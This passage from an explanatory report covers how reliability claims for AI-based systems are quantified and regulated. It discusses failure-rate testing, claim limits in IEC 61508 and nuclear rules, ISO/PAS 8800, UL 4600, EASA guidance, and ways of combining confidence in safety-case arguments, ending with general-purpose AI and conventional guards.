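| Credit in the safety case | Perception may miss | Monitor may miss | Failure-free test at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | everything | 3.3 million hazards |
| Monitor only | everything | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 million hazards |
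| Both equally | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3,200 hazards for each |

At 0.1 hazards an hour, encountering 3.3 million hazards would take 33 million hours, or about 3,800 years. Splitting the reliability requirement between perception and the monitor makes testing a thousand times shorter, but only if the monitor does as well on the hazards that perception misses as on the rest.

Testing is the only way to reach 9 × 10⁻⁷ for a neural network that nobody understands in detail. Proof can also support a conventional monitor, which is the main reason to prefer relying on the monitor for assurance. But proof does not extend to learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a system whose guard depends on such perception needs some of both approaches. They complain that users of the trustworthiness perspective often fail to assess realistically what harm could occur and how much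 confidence they need.

### Claim limits

Some standards and regulators set a claim limit, which is the lowest failure rate that anyone may claim in a safety case. The system's actual failure rate may well be lower.

IEC 61508 sets its requirements in bands. For systems that act on demand, the strictest level, SIL 4, covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per demand, so sources quote different figures for it. Zhao and colleagues give the upper bound, 10⁻⁴, while *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound, 10⁻⁵. The lower bound is also the lowest failure rate that can be claimed for a single system, which is 10⁻⁵ per demand or, for continuous operation, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The standard's reason is that these figures are about the best that complex programmable systems can currently achieve, though simple systems may do better.

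Nuclear regulators are generally stricter, and accept claims of little better than 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for a single software-based system. The British limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults applies to several redundant systems together. Design mistakes are the main concern, because engineers cannot calculate how often they will cause failures, as they can for parts that wear out. Testing also becomes impractical as the claimed failure rate falls. If each simulated demand takes an hour, showing 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about five years, and showing 10⁻⁵ takes more than fifty.

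A claim limit is also a rough allowance for doubt. In the earlier aircraft example, the formula for doubt turned a claim of 10⁻⁹ into an expected failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the same as the IEC limit. The formula's advantage is that its result changes with better evidence, but a fixed limit is harder to weaken by argument, which matters when a developer under commercial pressure supplies the confidence figure.

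These limits come from experience with conventional software. They are no evidence that a neural network can reach 10⁻⁴.

### What standards for AI now ask for

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is provisional and may later become a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262, and developers who follow it must write safety requirements for the AI part, show that their data are adequate, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. It does not set a failure rate for neural networks.

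UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, independent assessment, and measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption, and it lists the subjects the safety case must address. The developer chooses the safety target and must justify it. A shuttle company could therefore follow the seven steps above under UL 4600, but following the standard would not alone show that the shuttle meets a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

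Aviation has set stricter limits. Its engineers grade each item of hardware or software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA said that it would at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B, because there was little operating experience and no agreed way yet to meet some of the objectives for the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it would accept only level D. Designers can sometimes lower an item's level when independent items back each other up, but EASA ruled this out for items inside the learned part.

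For the items it accepts, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning systematic evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works on new data. Pai's taxiway-sign detector, whose failure counts as minor, could qualify, but not a network that alone decided whether an airliner was about to stall.

EASA has been turning this guidance into rules. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 and responds to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. It would also bar systems from learning in service, so developers would have to retrain them offline and release each new version through a controlled process. That makes the statistics easier, because a record of safe operation then belongs to a known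 version. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) says that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to aircraft operations with no human present. This wider scope does not by itself allow learned components at levels A and B. In a paper for a regulators' conference that September, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It suggested that regulators ask, for example, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and how the operator would detect a decline in performance.

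*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a review from May 2026, still finds the regulatory efforts fragmented and exploratory. None of these documents provides a method for turning a network's test results into a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor needs a way to derive a figure like the 95% in the shuttle example. A real safety case may contain hundreds of claims, each with its own evidence, and several methods exist for combining the assessor's confidence in them.

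The simplest way to combine confidence in the claims of a safety case is to multiply. If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims and the assessor is 99% confident in each, the overall confidence is 82%. A more cautious method, which doesn't assume independence, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, giving 80%. With 100 such claims, the first method gives 37% and the second gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both methods, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer do so for general use, because the result is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works.

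Other methods avoid this, but some have worse problems. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them and, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount, found that every one could produce implausible results. In one example, confidence in a system's safety depended on a list of hazards being complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

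Average confidence is also easy to distort. Two claims with confidence of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply relies on Assurance 2.0, their method for writing safety cases. Assessors first check that each conclusion follows logically from the claims below it and that those claims can be accepted as true. They also record objections, called defeaters, and must either refute each one or accept it as a negligible risk. They calculate confidence only after these steps. A hazard list with 0.01% confidence would fail the first check, so the assessors would never reach the calculation.

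The calculation now depends on why a conclusion rests on several claims. If a test and a mathematical analysis address the same worry in different ways, together they can give more confidence than either alone. If each claim covers a separate part of the problem, the method can average the confidence in them. It still multiplies the result by the confidence in any condition on which the whole step depends, such as the completeness of the hazard list. In Graydon and Holloway's example, 90% confidence in the other claims and 85% in the list give 76.5%. On the split claim, Bloomfield and Rushby answer that each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole, so splitting it should not make the average jump.

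This works better for absurd cases than for ordinary ones. Suppose a shuttle has 20 hazards, and the assessor is 99% confident that the developers have controlled each of the first 19 and 80% confident about the last. All 20 claims might pass the logical check. The average confidence is 98%, the product is 66%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 61%. With the shuttle's fallback rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a doubt of 2% gives an expected rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but a doubt of 39% gives 4 × 10⁻⁵. The average is the confidence that a hazard picked at random is controlled, but the formula for expected risk uses the probability that the whole analysis is right, so the cautious choice here is to add the doubts.

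In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) have an assessor mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. The assessor marks a claim true or false only if the evidence is strong or someone can reliably control whether the claim holds. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain, its conclusion is also uncertain.

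Their example is a neural network that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. Good evidence shows that it finds as many cracks in test images as human experts do. The developers want to claim that it is as good as an expert inspecting the structure in person. Nobody knows whether experts find more cracks in person than in photographs, so this top claim is uncertain. A score of 90% could have hidden this uncertainty, which more tests on photographs could not resolve.

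Hafver and colleagues warn that probabilities can suggest more precision than the knowledge behind them supports. But a regulator cannot decide from the word "uncertain" whether a shuttle may run for 1,000 hours or 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example of each danger. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that left out their engineers' concerns. A reasonable compromise is to use the three-valued check to find gaps like the one in the crack detector, and to calculate probabilities only after closing them.

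### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no fixed route or list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out eight steps of conventional safety engineering, from describing the environment to writing the overall safety case. The first five concern the environment, the requirements and the hazards, and a model's developer can hardly do them without knowing how people will use the model. The next two require an understanding of how the model works inside, which the developer also lacks.

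Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They thought this evidence gave "very low confidence". The frameworks mostly proposed to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, and did not mention independent guards. One research programme, "Guaranteed Safe AI", does aim for numerical guarantees, using a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby count these as three of the eight steps, and hazard analysis is among the missing ones.

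When researchers do quantify reliability, they usually report percentages, not powers of ten. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) built on 15 models. They measured whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, still works when instructions are reworded or faults occur, and can predict when it is likely to fail. Over 24 months of model releases, these scores improved much less than accuracy did. Newer models may do better, but the scale is coarse by the standards of safety engineering. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task scores 0.64 out of 1 for consistency of outcome.

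Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. Their safety measure combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the result is. It describes performance on a benchmark and does not give an upper limit on the rate of serious failures in use.

Zhao's 2026 proposal to limit serious failures in customer service to 2.5% of conversations has the form of a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a much lower rate, one failure in a million demands, as an example of what "rarely" means for an assured system. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about three million representative conversations without a serious failure.

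For a popular chatbot, three million conversations are easy to collect but harder to judge. If an automatic checker wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, people could read the 3,000 flagged ones. They would not see the failures the checker missed, and a checker built on a similar model might miss the same ones. Some harm also leaves no trace in the conversation, as when a user follows bad medical advice a week later.

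Even a serious failure rate of one in a million may be too high, since a service that answered a billion requests a day would fail seriously 1,000 times a day. Waiting for failures and then correcting them is not an option for harms that society could not recover from.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend working through representative applications in detail. In a narrow application, a conventional guard can again support a much stronger claim than the model can. If a billing assistant can issue refunds only through an ordinary program that rejects refunds above $50, the company can limit its loss on each refund without knowing how often the model makes mistakes. The guard does not stop the assistant from giving a customer wrong advice.
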